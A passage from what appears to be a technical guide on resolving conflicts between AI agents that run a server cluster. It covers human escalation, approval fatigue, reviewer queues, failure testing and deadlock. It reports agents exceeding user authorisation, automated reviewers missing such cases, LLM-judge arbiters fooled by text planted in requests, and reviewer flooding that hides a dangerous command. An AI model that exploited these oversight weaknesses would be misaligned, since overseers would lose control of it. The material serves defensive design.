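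A clear rule is therefore necessary, but it can fail if people have to remember it under pressure. On the server cluster, software can carry out the handover. Suppose the lead has authority over every server until a separate detector confirms an intrusion, and the security agent then takes over the affected server. The gateway should then refuse further commands from the lead for that server, cancel any shutdown in progress and notify both agents. That way, the handover does not depend on the security agent sending a message or the lead reading one.

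## Passing the conflict to a person

A person can also decide between conflicting commands. Escalation suits conflicts that an automatic rule can't settle, or that the company doesn't want it to settle. But people are slow to respond, sometimes asleep, and less careful after many requests, so an escalation rule needs much more detail than an instruction to ask a human.

### The parts of an escalation rule

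*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes an architecture for enforcing rules on AI agents and gives an example from purchasing. When an agent tries to place an order of €50,000 or more, the software holds the order and sends it to a group of procurement managers. If nobody decides within 600 seconds, the software refuses the order. The software chooses which orders to hold by comparing their amounts with the threshold, so no model has to judge which orders are important.

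A rule for server 7 could look like this.

| Part | Rule for server 7 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The server may be compromised, and the other servers are near their limits |
| Recipient | The engineer on call, then the head of operations |
| What the person sees | The conflicting commands, the effects of each, the evidence and the time left |
| Deadline | 15 minutes |
| Safe default meanwhile | Keep the server running, but send it no new traffic |
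| If nobody answers | Isolate the server and leave it running |

The person who receives the conflict needs the authority to choose any of the outcomes. An engineer who is not allowed to risk an outage can only pass the question on, which uses up some of the time left before the deadline.

Many approval requests show only a command, so the reader has to work out what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The engineer should instead see the command's consequences, such as that a shutdown will erase the traces of the login from memory, or that isolation will disconnect current customers.

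The engineer also needs direct access to the login records, because an agent's summary may be wrong or leave out the conflict. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight is meaningful only if the person can independently see what is happening.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of request in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One asks the person only to confirm an action, and the other lets the person change the action's details or add information. Conflicts between agents usually need the second kind, because the best answer may be one that no agent proposed, such as starting server 9 before isolating server 7.

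### Why doing nothing favours one agent

If the gateway holds all three commands until the engineer answers, it in effect favors the reliability agent during the wait. Server 7 stays connected and keeps taking traffic, which is most of what that agent requested. Meanwhile, the company keeps paying for the server, and any intruder keeps access to it.

Every other default also favours someone.

| While the person decides | Cost | Reliability | Security |
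|---|---|---|---|
| Hold all commands | Server still costs money | Keeps all its capacity | Intruder may keep access |
| Send no new traffic | Server still costs money | Keeps current customers, loses spare capacity | New customers are safe, but the intruder may reach other servers |
| Isolate, leave running | Server still costs money | Loses the server | Gets what it requested |
| Shut down | Gets what it requested | Loses the server | Loses the evidence in memory |

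The designer should compare the harm each default action could do before a person answers, and check whether anyone could undo that harm. The second check rules out a shutdown. Sending no new traffic is reasonable for a few minutes, but isolation is probably better if the answer may take all night.

Besanson requires the software to refuse an action when nobody can review it in time. If the software approved actions automatically instead, they would go unreviewed whenever the reviewer was busy. Refusal works well for a purchase order, because no money is spent. For server 7, refusing all three commands is the same as holding them, so the rule has to specify the state the server should be in.

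An agent that benefits from the default also benefits from delaying the decision. If the gateway holds all commands and lets agents choose when to escalate, the reliability agent can keep server 7 in service just by asking for a person's opinion. The gateway should therefore apply the escalation trigger itself.

### How long one reviewer takes

Suppose one engineer receives an average of 10 conflicts an hour, and each takes an average of 5 minutes to review. Although this is only 50 minutes of work an hour, a conflict waits an average of 25 minutes before its review starts, so the average time from arrival to decision is 30 minutes.

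This result assumes that conflicts arrive at random and independently, that the engineer takes them in order and never has a break, and that review times vary exponentially (many short reviews and a few long ones). If *λ* conflicts arrive per hour and the engineer can review *μ* per hour, the average time to a decision, in hours, is

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*).

Here *μ* is 12 and *λ* is 10, so *W* is half an hour.

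| Conflicts per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 minutes |
| 6 | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 60 minutes |
| 12 | Grows without limit |

If conflicts arrive at an average of 12 an hour, exactly as many as the engineer can review, the queue will keep growing. Conflicts arrive unevenly, and the engineer can't use a quiet spell to review ones that haven't happened yet, so the lost minutes add up.

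Besanson gives the formula for several reviewers. At 10 conflicts an hour, a second engineer would cut the average resolution time from 30 minutes to about 6. But *Queue & AI* (2026), which models human review of AI work, notes that the limit is often the availability of a few senior reviewers or specialists. Extra staff won't help with an intrusion if only one person is qualified to judge it.

Uneven review times lengthen the delay. If nine reviews in ten take 2 minutes and the tenth takes 32, the average is still 5 minutes, but the average wait before a review starts rises from 25 minutes to 53. Conflicts also tend to come in bursts. If one intrusion sets off 12 conflicts at once, the last decision comes after about an hour.

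Besanson puts a single call to a strong language model at tens of seconds and a tool call at a few seconds or less. At 30 seconds a step, an AI agent takes 60 steps before an average conflict is decided. Some conflicts are over much sooner. The agents in the Kubernetes experiment created the faulty canary and missed it within about eight seconds, and the collision at Überlingen came 50 seconds after the first TCAS warning. People have to choose the rule for conflicts this fast in advance.

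For slower conflicts, Besanson's test is whether the expected wait for a decision is shorter than the time in which someone can still undo the action. Passing this test doesn't guarantee a decision in time, because some waits are much longer than the average. When the average is 30 minutes, 37% of decisions take longer than that and 14% take more than an hour.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. On the cluster, the cost agent is the obvious one to pause, since dealing with an idle server can usually wait until morning.

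### The assistant that kept a team waiting

A slow answer can also delay people and agents who have no part in the decision. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California began using Electric Elves, a system that gave each member a software assistant called Friday. One of its jobs was to tell the other assistants whether its user would be on time for a meeting. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how this went wrong.

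The first version of the assistant, Friday, learned from its user when to decide alone and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other participants sat in the meeting room not knowing whether to start. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday decided if the user didn't answer within five minutes. One assistant reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

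The time limit ended the waiting, but the assistant then had to decide without the information it had asked for. To address this, the researchers planned a whole sequence of steps in advance. They write H when the person has control, A when the agent decides, and D for a change that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. H(5)A means "ask the person, wait up to five minutes, then decide". H(5)DH(10)A means "ask, wait up to five minutes, postpone the meeting, wait up to ten more, then decide".

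The agent chooses a sequence by weighing the quality of each possible decision against the harm caused by waiting for it. It should take control back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of the person's better judgement.

Suppose an engineer's decision about server 7 is worth $300 more than the gateway's, and waiting costs $20 a minute. If the expected remaining wait is always five minutes, however long the gateway has already waited, waiting costs $100 on average and is worthwhile. If a queue raises the expected wait to 30 minutes, the average cost is $600 and the gateway should decide at once. If the expected wait stays at five minutes but the cost jumps to $80 a minute after ten minutes, the gateway should ask the engineer, wait up to ten minutes for an answer, and then decide itself if none has come.

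Scerri and colleagues estimated the value of several sequences for Friday. A higher number is better.

| Situation | Decide alone | Wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 14.6 | 7.7 |

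The enormous losses come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little. The ranking of the options is more informative. Waiting indefinitely was always worst, and the best alternative depended on the situation. Users took about five minutes to answer in the office but about an hour on a handheld device, so postponing a meeting for an absent user often gained nothing.

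The revised assistants could postpone a meeting at most three times. Users could also set their own limits, such as forbidding Friday to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. Over seven months the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings, and the revised version never repeated the serious mistakes. The users were the researchers' own group and there was no comparison group, but the failures of the simpler rules are still convincing.

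A sequence for server 7 might be:

1. Send the server no new traffic, ask the engineer on call, and start server 9, which takes five minutes.
2. If there is no answer after five minutes, isolate server 7 if server 9 can take over its customers. Otherwise, ask the head of operations.
3. If there is still no answer after 15 minutes, isolate server 7 anyway and leave it running.

Starting server 9 allows more time for a decision and reduces the harm a wrong one would do. The sequence never shuts server 7 down, so the evidence is kept even if nobody answers all night.

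### How people handle approval requests

Scerri and colleagues assumed that when users answered, they answered correctly. Recent evidence from AI agents makes this hard to assume when a person gets many requests, because people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

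An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, with a refusal rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer on a live system, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, 13.6% is a very low rate when reading the request was the testers' only safeguard.

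Developers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

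People did better in a study of everyday tasks such as email and travel. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who decided on each action individually blocked about 60% of the seven. The plain descriptions and small number of requests may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's result, though the tasks also differed.

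Escalating more conflicts can make a system less safe because reviewers tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. When the system escalated every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan did not test real reviewers. The model also suggests that an intruder who controls one agent could flood the engineer with harmless requests and hide a dangerous one among them. The gateway should therefore limit how many conflicts one agent can cause it to escalate.

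Developers of coding agents have responded by moving most approvals from people to software. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The reviewer goes back to asking a person after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. An earlier version ended the run if there was nobody to ask. In OpenAI's Codex, a separate agent now reviews requests to cross the boundary of the restricted environment, but the boundary itself stays the same (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

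The automated reviewers also make mistakes. In Anthropic's March tests, its reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which include most of the changes the three agents make to the cluster.

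### What a person can add

An automated reviewer of this kind checks whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised. On server 7, all three agents have permission to act and are pursuing the goals the company gave them. The reviewer might reject the shutdown because it destroys evidence, but it has no basis for deciding how many failed requests that evidence is worth. The answer depends on what the company values, and the choice affects customers who have no say in it. In Anthropic's migration experiment, agents settled such a choice among themselves with a speed test.

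People may also have information the agents lack. The engineer may have heard that the unfamiliar login belongs to a contractor testing the company's security, or that the police have asked for the server's records. In Electric Elves, software chose the speaker for five of seven research meetings, and people chose the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. People can also work around a broken system, as Amazon's engineers did when they restored DynamoDB's addresses by hand.

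Passing the conflict to a person also makes someone accountable for the decision. A company can ask an engineer to justify a decision, and customers or a court can hold the company to the answer. An agent can produce an explanation, but it can't compensate anyone or lose its job. For AI systems classed as high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which Besanson quotes, requires that a person can disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Still, accountability is fair only if the person had the time, information and authority to decide. An engineer who approves 200 requests in a shift may be blamed for a decision they had no time to consider.

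The evidence of fatigue comes mostly from frequent requests about single commands. It is a strong reason not to send people hundreds of those, but it doesn't show much about how well they judge a few serious conflicts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of the rejected plans are surely matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people engage more when asked about the direction of the work. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer who uses automated review for all his own coding goes back to checking each action when the work affects other teams.

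The company should therefore use people's attention for conflicts between legitimate goals, and let software handle routine checks. It can also ask people to settle common conflicts in advance, for example by deciding that the cost agent always gives way during a suspected intrusion. This takes some discipline, because people may put off the decision. When Yan let participants set standing rules, they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. When asked, they approved most of the unwanted actions and blocked only about 40%, fewer than the people who had no standing rules.

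If firm rules settle six of the ten conflicts that arrive each hour, the engineer gets four, and the average time to a decision falls from 30 minutes to 7.5. The company can check whether the engineer still reads them by occasionally inserting a fake request that a careful reviewer would refuse, as Reid and colleagues also recommend.

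## Checking for single points of failure

A fake request shows whether the engineer still reads incoming requests. To find single points of failure, the designer can test every other part of the scheme by making it fail on purpose and watching what happens to the servers.

### The removal test

The test needs a copy of the cluster that no customers use, and a conflict whose right outcome the designer already knows.

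1. List every part that the decision depends on. Besides the three agents and the gateway, this includes the login records, the load figures, the table of ranks, the network, the passwords and the company that hosts the models.
2. Run the conflict with everything working and record the result.
3. Switch off one part and run the conflict again. Repeat with the part frozen on its last answer, and then with it giving wrong answers.
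4. After each run, check whether a wrong command took effect and whether a needed command failed to.
5. Restore the part and move on to the next.

Suppose the designer switches off the login records. The security agent finds no unfamiliar login and sends no command, so the gateway lets the cost agent shut down server 7. The evidence is lost even though the gateway worked correctly, so the login records are a single point of failure. The gateway could instead refuse all shutdowns while the records are missing. That protects the evidence, but the cost agent then can't stop any server until someone repairs the records.

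*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can introduce faults into messages between agents and into calls to a model or other software. It does not yet cover faults in an agent's memory, and people still have to compare the records of runs manually.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran more than 29,000 trials of this kind on teams of AI agents. Their results suggest that the designer should confirm that each planned fault occurred and read the log even when the outcome is right. Of their 16,200 scheduled faults, 318 never occurred. In one set of trials, a team completed every task despite the faults, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence.

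### Silent, stuck and confidently wrong

An arbiter can fail in three ways, and each needs a different check. It can stop answering, which a time limit detects. It can get stuck enforcing an old decision, such as isolating server 7, whatever new requests arrive. A stuck arbiter may still respond to a basic check that it is running, so the test must be a request whose correct answer changes from time to time. Finally, an arbiter can answer promptly and in the correct format but choose the wrong command, which only an independent check of the decision can catch.

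Experiments with AI agents suggest that silence is the easiest of the three to handle. When Zhou and colleagues blocked a message containing evidence, every resulting failure with complete records produced an immediate warning sign. When the message arrived with part of its content missing, 76.2% of the failures produced no immediate warning sign. *OrchestraBench* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on chains of arithmetic. The agent recovered in all 30 runs in which a tool failed, because it did the calculation itself. It never recovered when it received conflicting results from other agents, and the error spread to every later step.

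A controller can detect that it is stuck and still fail to recover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs, some of them from Magentic-One, a system in which a lead agent keeps a ledger of the team's progress. The ledger flagged loops, but the system did not respond to them effectively. Of the 95 runs, 72 ended with a wrong answer and 23 with no answer, so testing only for crashes would miss the more common kind of failure.

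### What each rule depends on

| Rule | Critical part | If it is silent | If it is stuck | If it is confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | The top-ranked controller | The next controller takes over | It blocks all the others | Its bad commands beat good ones |
| Layering | The override connection | The lower layer stays in control | The lower layer never regains control | Bad signals replace good ones |
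| Voting | The vote counter | No command wins | An old result stays in force | A losing command takes effect |
| Designated authority | The authority | Nobody decides until a successor takes over | An old decision stays in force | Every controller follows the bad decision |
| Escalation | The person | The deadline passes and the default applies | The person approves everything | The bad decision also has a person's approval |

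Voting protects against a controller that votes wrongly, but not against an error in the component that counts the votes. The table leaves out the gateway, which all five rules depend on in the server cluster, and the devices that carry out the commands.

### Why extra voters help so little

Redundancy in one part of a scheme doesn't make up for a weak part elsewhere. With three agents that are each available 95% of the time, a two-of-three vote is available 99.3% of the time, as in the earlier quorum example. If the votes go to an arbiter that is available 99% of the time, the whole scheme is available 0.993 × 0.99 = 98.3% of the time. It is unavailable for about 150 hours a year, about 88 of them because of the arbiter.

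| Set-up | Scheme available |
|---|---|
| Three agents at 95%, arbiter at 99% | 98.28% |
| Five agents at 95%, three votes needed, arbiter at 99% | 98.89% |
| Three agents at 99%, arbiter at 99% | 98.97% |
| Three agents at 95%, arbiter at 99.9% | 99.18% |

Adding agents can't raise the scheme's availability above 99% until the company improves the arbiter. These figures also count only silence as failure, so an arbiter that is stuck or confidently wrong counts as available.

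### Hidden common causes

The calculation assumes that the agents fail independently. Suppose instead they all use one model provider, and its outages account for 2 of the 5 percentage points of each agent's unavailability. The vote is then available only 97.7% of the time, because a provider outage stops all three agents at once.

Agents can share much more than a provider.

| Shared part | How it can affect all the agents at once |
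|---|---|
| Model | They misread the same evidence in the same way |
| Provider | One outage silences them |
| Prompt | One ambiguous instruction misleads them |
| Tool | One faulty monitoring program gives them the same wrong load |
| Data source | One altered login record hides the intruder |
| Credentials | One expired password locks them out, or one stolen password lets an intruder act as any of them |

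The designer can find these by listing all six for every agent and for the arbiter, then running the removal test on anything that appears more than once. Reid and colleagues recommend auditing models, training data and prompts in this way, especially where one language model checks the work of another.

Sharing a model can cancel most of the benefit of a second agent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, had one agent hand its work to another in 18,000 trials. When both ran on the same small model, they failed together in 90.0% of the trials in which either failed. If each agent failed in 10% of cases, both would fail in about 9.5% of cases at this overlap. If their failures were independent, both would fail in only 1%.

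Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, since the second agent can inherit the first one's mistake. But replacing the second agent's model with a different one reduced the overlap significantly, so the shared model was part of the cause. Choosing the replacement from another company brought no significant further reduction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by contrast, found that models from the same developer share substantially more errors. Using another company's model is therefore sensible, but it doesn't replace measuring how often the agents fail together.

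*Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example similar to the server cluster. Three monitoring agents built on the same model family mistake a brief network delay for a hardware failure and switch to backup equipment unnecessarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns about failures from shared models and tools, but notes that evidence of them in deployed systems is still limited.

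### When the arbiter is a language model

A language model used as an arbiter receives both its instructions and the agents' requests as text. It cannot always tell them apart, so a sentence inside a request can affect the decision as if it were an instruction from the designer. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) explains that this weakness comes from the same ability to follow instructions that makes the models useful.

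Even text that contains no instructions can mislead a model that judges other models' work. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o wrongly approved answers with almost no content in up to 35% of cases, and some openly available models did so in 60% to 90%, though these models are now old. Filters that look for manipulated text are also unreliable. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which three such filters missed between 40% and 100% of the attacks.

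An honest agent can cause the same problem. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* that a comment marking a bug as corrected could lead agents to accept code that still contained it. Similarly, the cost agent might read an outdated note and tell the arbiter that the security team has finished with server 7.

The gateway can limit the damage by applying the firm rules before the arbiter sees any requests. If a conventional program has already rejected a request to shut down an isolated server, no wording can make the arbiter allow it. The program should also give the arbiter facts it has checked itself, such as the server's current status, separately from the agents' claims. The arbiter can still choose the wrong command from those that remain, so the designer should include a misleading request in the removal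 test.

### Faulty agents in different team structures

Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent in each team faulty without telling the others and measured how much the team's performance fell. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and did tasks such as writing code and translating.

| Structure | How the agents work together | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
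| Flat | The agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent judges the others' work | 5.5% |

The researchers attribute the hierarchical teams' strong result to the higher-level agent, which sees several answers to the same problem and can spot the odd one out. But the faulty agent in these tests was always a worker. In additional tests on one flat and one linear system, a faulty agent that assigned tasks did more harm than a faulty agent that carried them out. The linear system's code scored 22.0 out of 100 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer.

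In a study by Zhou and colleagues, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks when messages were faulty, while sequential teams completed 3.3% and hierarchical teams 3.2%. This seems to contradict the main result, but the hierarchical teams had one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor had no second answer to compare. The flat teams also had an extra route that took the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the decision.

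The benefit depended on where the fault occurred. Flat teams succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the others when a message disappeared after the routes had split, but the difference was less than one point when it disappeared before the split. Five of the six faults in the main comparison came after the split, which favoured the flat teams. Together, the two studies suggest that having a second answer or route matters more than whether the team has a leader.

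Adding that route helped more than using a better model. On a common set of faults, changing to the flat structure rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. In a smaller test, the second route stopped helping once the same fault affected both routes, and all 18 runs failed. On the cluster, the security agent could send its evidence both through the gateway and directly to the engineer on call. This helps if the gateway loses the message, but not if the login records are wrong.

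### How errors spread from the centre

In a centrally coordinated system, how far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one plausible but outdated claim in teams of agents and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In two systems with a central agent, a claim that started with that agent reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one system and 15.9% in the other.

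Decentralised teams were not safe from the claim either. In the researchers' model, each agent that has accepted a false claim persuades a given neighbour with probability *β* in each round. An agent with *k* such neighbours therefore accepts it with probability

1 − (1 − *β*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A single message was less persuasive in the decentralised teams, where everyone exchanged messages, than in the centralised teams (the best-fitting values were 0.37 and 0.67). But an agent in a decentralised team that heard the claim from three others still had a 75% chance of accepting it, and the claim eventually reached about 98% of the agents in those teams. When the researchers planted the claim at the starting point of six widely used systems, it reached every agent in five of them. Some of those five had agents assigned to review the work.

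*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, structure and task. It used records of the agents' work to estimate how much each structure multiplied errors.

| Structure | Error multiplication | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Separate agents with no communication | 17.2 | 37.0% |
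| Decentralised team | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Coordinator plus direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Coordinator only | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The coordinator contained errors best, because it checked the agents' work before combining it. But teams with a coordinator completed slightly fewer tasks than decentralised teams. After the researchers accounted for other differences, such as efficiency, error multiplication had no significant direct effect on success. The numbers in the middle column are therefore a weak reason to choose a central arbiter.

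Other studies find that adding a coordinator shifts many failures to the coordinator. In *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026), a hierarchy reduced failures by workers from 51.2–64.5% to 13.1–20.7%. Most of the remaining failures were in assigning and adapting the work. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) tested four systems led by GPT-4o and traced most failures in each to the lead agent, up to 79.0% in one system. The lead agent often failed to reconcile conflicting reports, which an arbiter also has to do.

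Removing the lead creates another weakness. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of agents with no leader had to agree on a number, and none of them had a stake in its value. One disruptive agent was enough to make agreement collapse. The agents ran on small models, so stronger models may cope better.

For the server cluster, these findings support a central arbiter that compares evidence from several sources, and they count against one that simply passes on its own judgement. The company should check the arbiter more strictly than any single agent, since its mistakes have the widest effects. The results also vary by task. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) found no mix of central and local control that was best everywhere, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats any choice of structure as a hypothesis to test.

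### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy for an arbiter that stops responding is a standby arbiter. If two arbiters are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time, which raises the availability of the scheme with three voters from 98.3% to 99.3%. If a tenth of each arbiter's downtime has a cause that affects both, such as an outage at their shared provider, both are down about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as much.

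The standby must also detect when the first arbiter has failed. *PANDA* (2026) describes a design in which agents regularly send each other short test messages. If an agent doesn't answer, the sender asks several others to try contacting it before concluding that it has failed. A lead agent can also store its plan and progress with another agent so a replacement can continue the work.

A false alarm can still leave two arbiters active at once, for instance when a network fault cuts the first arbiter off from the standby but not from the servers. The company therefore also needs leases and sequence numbers so that the devices accept commands from only one arbiter. A standby also helps little when the first arbiter makes a wrong decision with high confidence. If the standby runs on the same model and takes over the same stored plan, it will probably continue the mistake.

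Using different models reduces shared errors but may lower the quality of the work. In a preliminary test by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams with mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model. The company would also have to retest each model after every update.

Another remedy is to have agents check each other. Huang, Zhou and colleagues told agents to challenge the work they received and added an inspector that read and corrected every message. In one linear team, a faulty agent had reduced the code-writing score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0. But every message has to pass through the inspector, which adds delay and creates a new single point of failure. An inspector that can only raise an alarm is safer when it is wrong, but someone has to respond to the alarm.

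Agents can reduce the overhead of repeated checks by fetching evidence again only when a check finds something missing or inconsistent. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on runs without faults, this used 13% to 15% fewer web requests than fetching it again every time, with no loss of success. The fresh copy has to come from the original source, since a second copy of a corrupted message contains the same error.

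Finally, the engineer can have a way to isolate a server without the gateway, in case the gateway is silent or stuck. The Amazon outage showed how awkward repairs are when the repair tools depend on the system that needs repair. However, the network switch must then accept commands from a second source, so an intruder who steals the engineer's password could bypass every arbitration rule. To reduce this risk, the company can limit this emergency access to isolating and reconnecting servers, and require a second person to approve anything else.

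## Checking for deadlock, livelock and starvation

A scheme can stop even when every part works if each agent is waiting for another. The removal test won't reveal this, since no part has failed. The designer has to examine what each agent holds and what it is waiting for.

### The four conditions for deadlock

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, list four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock:

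- **Exclusive use:** only one controller at a time can use the thing in question.
- **Holding while waiting:** a controller keeps what it has while it waits for more.
- **No forced release:** nobody can take a thing from a controller that hasn't finished with it.
- **A circle of waiting:** each controller in the circle waits for something that the next one holds.

An everyday example of deadlock is a square of one-way streets with a car stuck at each corner. Two cars can't occupy the same space, no car can leave its space until the next one is free, and each waits for the car ahead. A tow truck would end the deadlock by removing one car, because breaking any one of the four conditions for deadlock is enough.

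### Drawing who waits for whom

Suppose an agent on the server cluster must reserve a server before changing it, and must also lock the shared record of spare capacity before taking a server out of service. The security agent has reserved server 7 and requests the record so it can isolate the server. The reliability agent has locked the record while it redistributes traffic, and requests server 7 so it can send traffic there. The cost agent has reserved server 4 and also requests the record.

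| Agent | Holds | Waits for | Current holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Server 7 | Capacity record | Reliability |
| Reliability | Capacity record | Server 7 | Security |
| Cost | Server 4 | Capacity record | Reliability |

To check for a deadlock, the designer draws an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent that holds what it needs, then follows the arrows. If they lead to an agent that isn't waiting, that agent can finish and release what it holds. If they lead back to an agent already visited, the agents in that circle are deadlocked. Here the arrows run from the cost agent to the reliability agent, from reliability to security, and from security back to reliability. The cost agent is stuck but isn't part of the circle, so making it give up server 4 would not end the deadlock. Either of the other two could end it by giving up what it holds.

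A gateway can run this check whenever a request has to wait. Before any agent runs, the designer should also draw the waits that could occur. Coffman and colleagues show that a deadlock can become inevitable before anything stops. Once the security agent holds server 7 and the reliability agent holds the record, both may still be working, but they will deadlock unless one of them changes its plan.

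The arrows are not enough when several identical things are available. Suppose each of the three agents holds one of three spare servers, and security and reliability each want one more. Their arrows form a circle, but the cost agent needs nothing else. When it finishes, its server lets one of the others finish, and then the last. Coffman and colleagues give a procedure for such cases:

1. Count the units that are free.
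2. Find an agent whose outstanding request fits within that number, and assume that it finishes and returns everything it holds.
3. Add those units to the free ones and repeat.

Any agents left over at the end are deadlocked. If the cost agent also wanted another server, all three would be left over.

The drawing should also show when agents are waiting for messages, reports or approvals. These waits are easy to miss with AI agents, because an agent that checks every minute for another agent's report looks busy and the gateway has no record that it is waiting. The gateway can ask agents to register what they are waiting for, but it needs a time limit for those that don't.

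### Testing the five rules

Fixed priority prevents deadlock only if a higher-ranked agent can take resources from a lower-ranked one. If rank only decides which agent is next in the queue, the security agent still waits for the record that the reliability agent holds. With forced release, an agent waits only for agents that rank above it, so they can't end up waiting for each other in a circle. The drawback is starvation, because higher-ranked agents can interrupt the cost agent repeatedly, without limit. A common remedy is ageing, in which a request gains rank the longer it waits. An aged request must still obey the firm constraints, such as the ban on stopping isolated servers.

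Layers rarely deadlock, since they send signals without waiting for a reply, but they can livelock by repeatedly overriding each other. For example, a detector might isolate server 7 after a strange login. A capacity guard then finds the other servers near their limits and reconnects server 7. The login is still in the records, so the detector isolates the server again. The designer can find such loops by drawing an arrow from each layer to every layer it can override and labelling each arrow with the signal being overridden. A cycle of arrows with the same label is a possible livelock. Giving one layer final authority over that signal removes the loop.

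Votes can tie or fall short of a quorum, and AI agents often fail to finish a vote even when no one obstructs it. *Can AI Agents Agree?* tested whether agents could agree on a number. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or timed out after 50 rounds. With no disruptive agents, 41.6% of 600 runs reached a valid agreement, and most failures were timeouts rather than wrong answers. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Merely warning the agents that some might be malicious lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

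These were small models. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also reports failures in groups where classical theory guarantees a working method exists. Passing the agents' proposals through a classical consensus filter restored agreement when all the agents could communicate with each other. On the cluster, a conventional program should therefore close the vote at a deadline and apply the default, without asking the agents whether they have finished.

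A designated authority can deadlock with the agents that report to it. Suppose the lead won't decide about server 7 until it has the security agent's report, but the security agent needs the lead's permission to inspect the server's memory. Each waits for the other, even though neither holds a lock. Letting agents inspect servers without permission prevents this deadlock, and a deadline for reports lets the lead decide with the information it has. A team can also stall without a circular wait, as in the large teams where most agents never acted.

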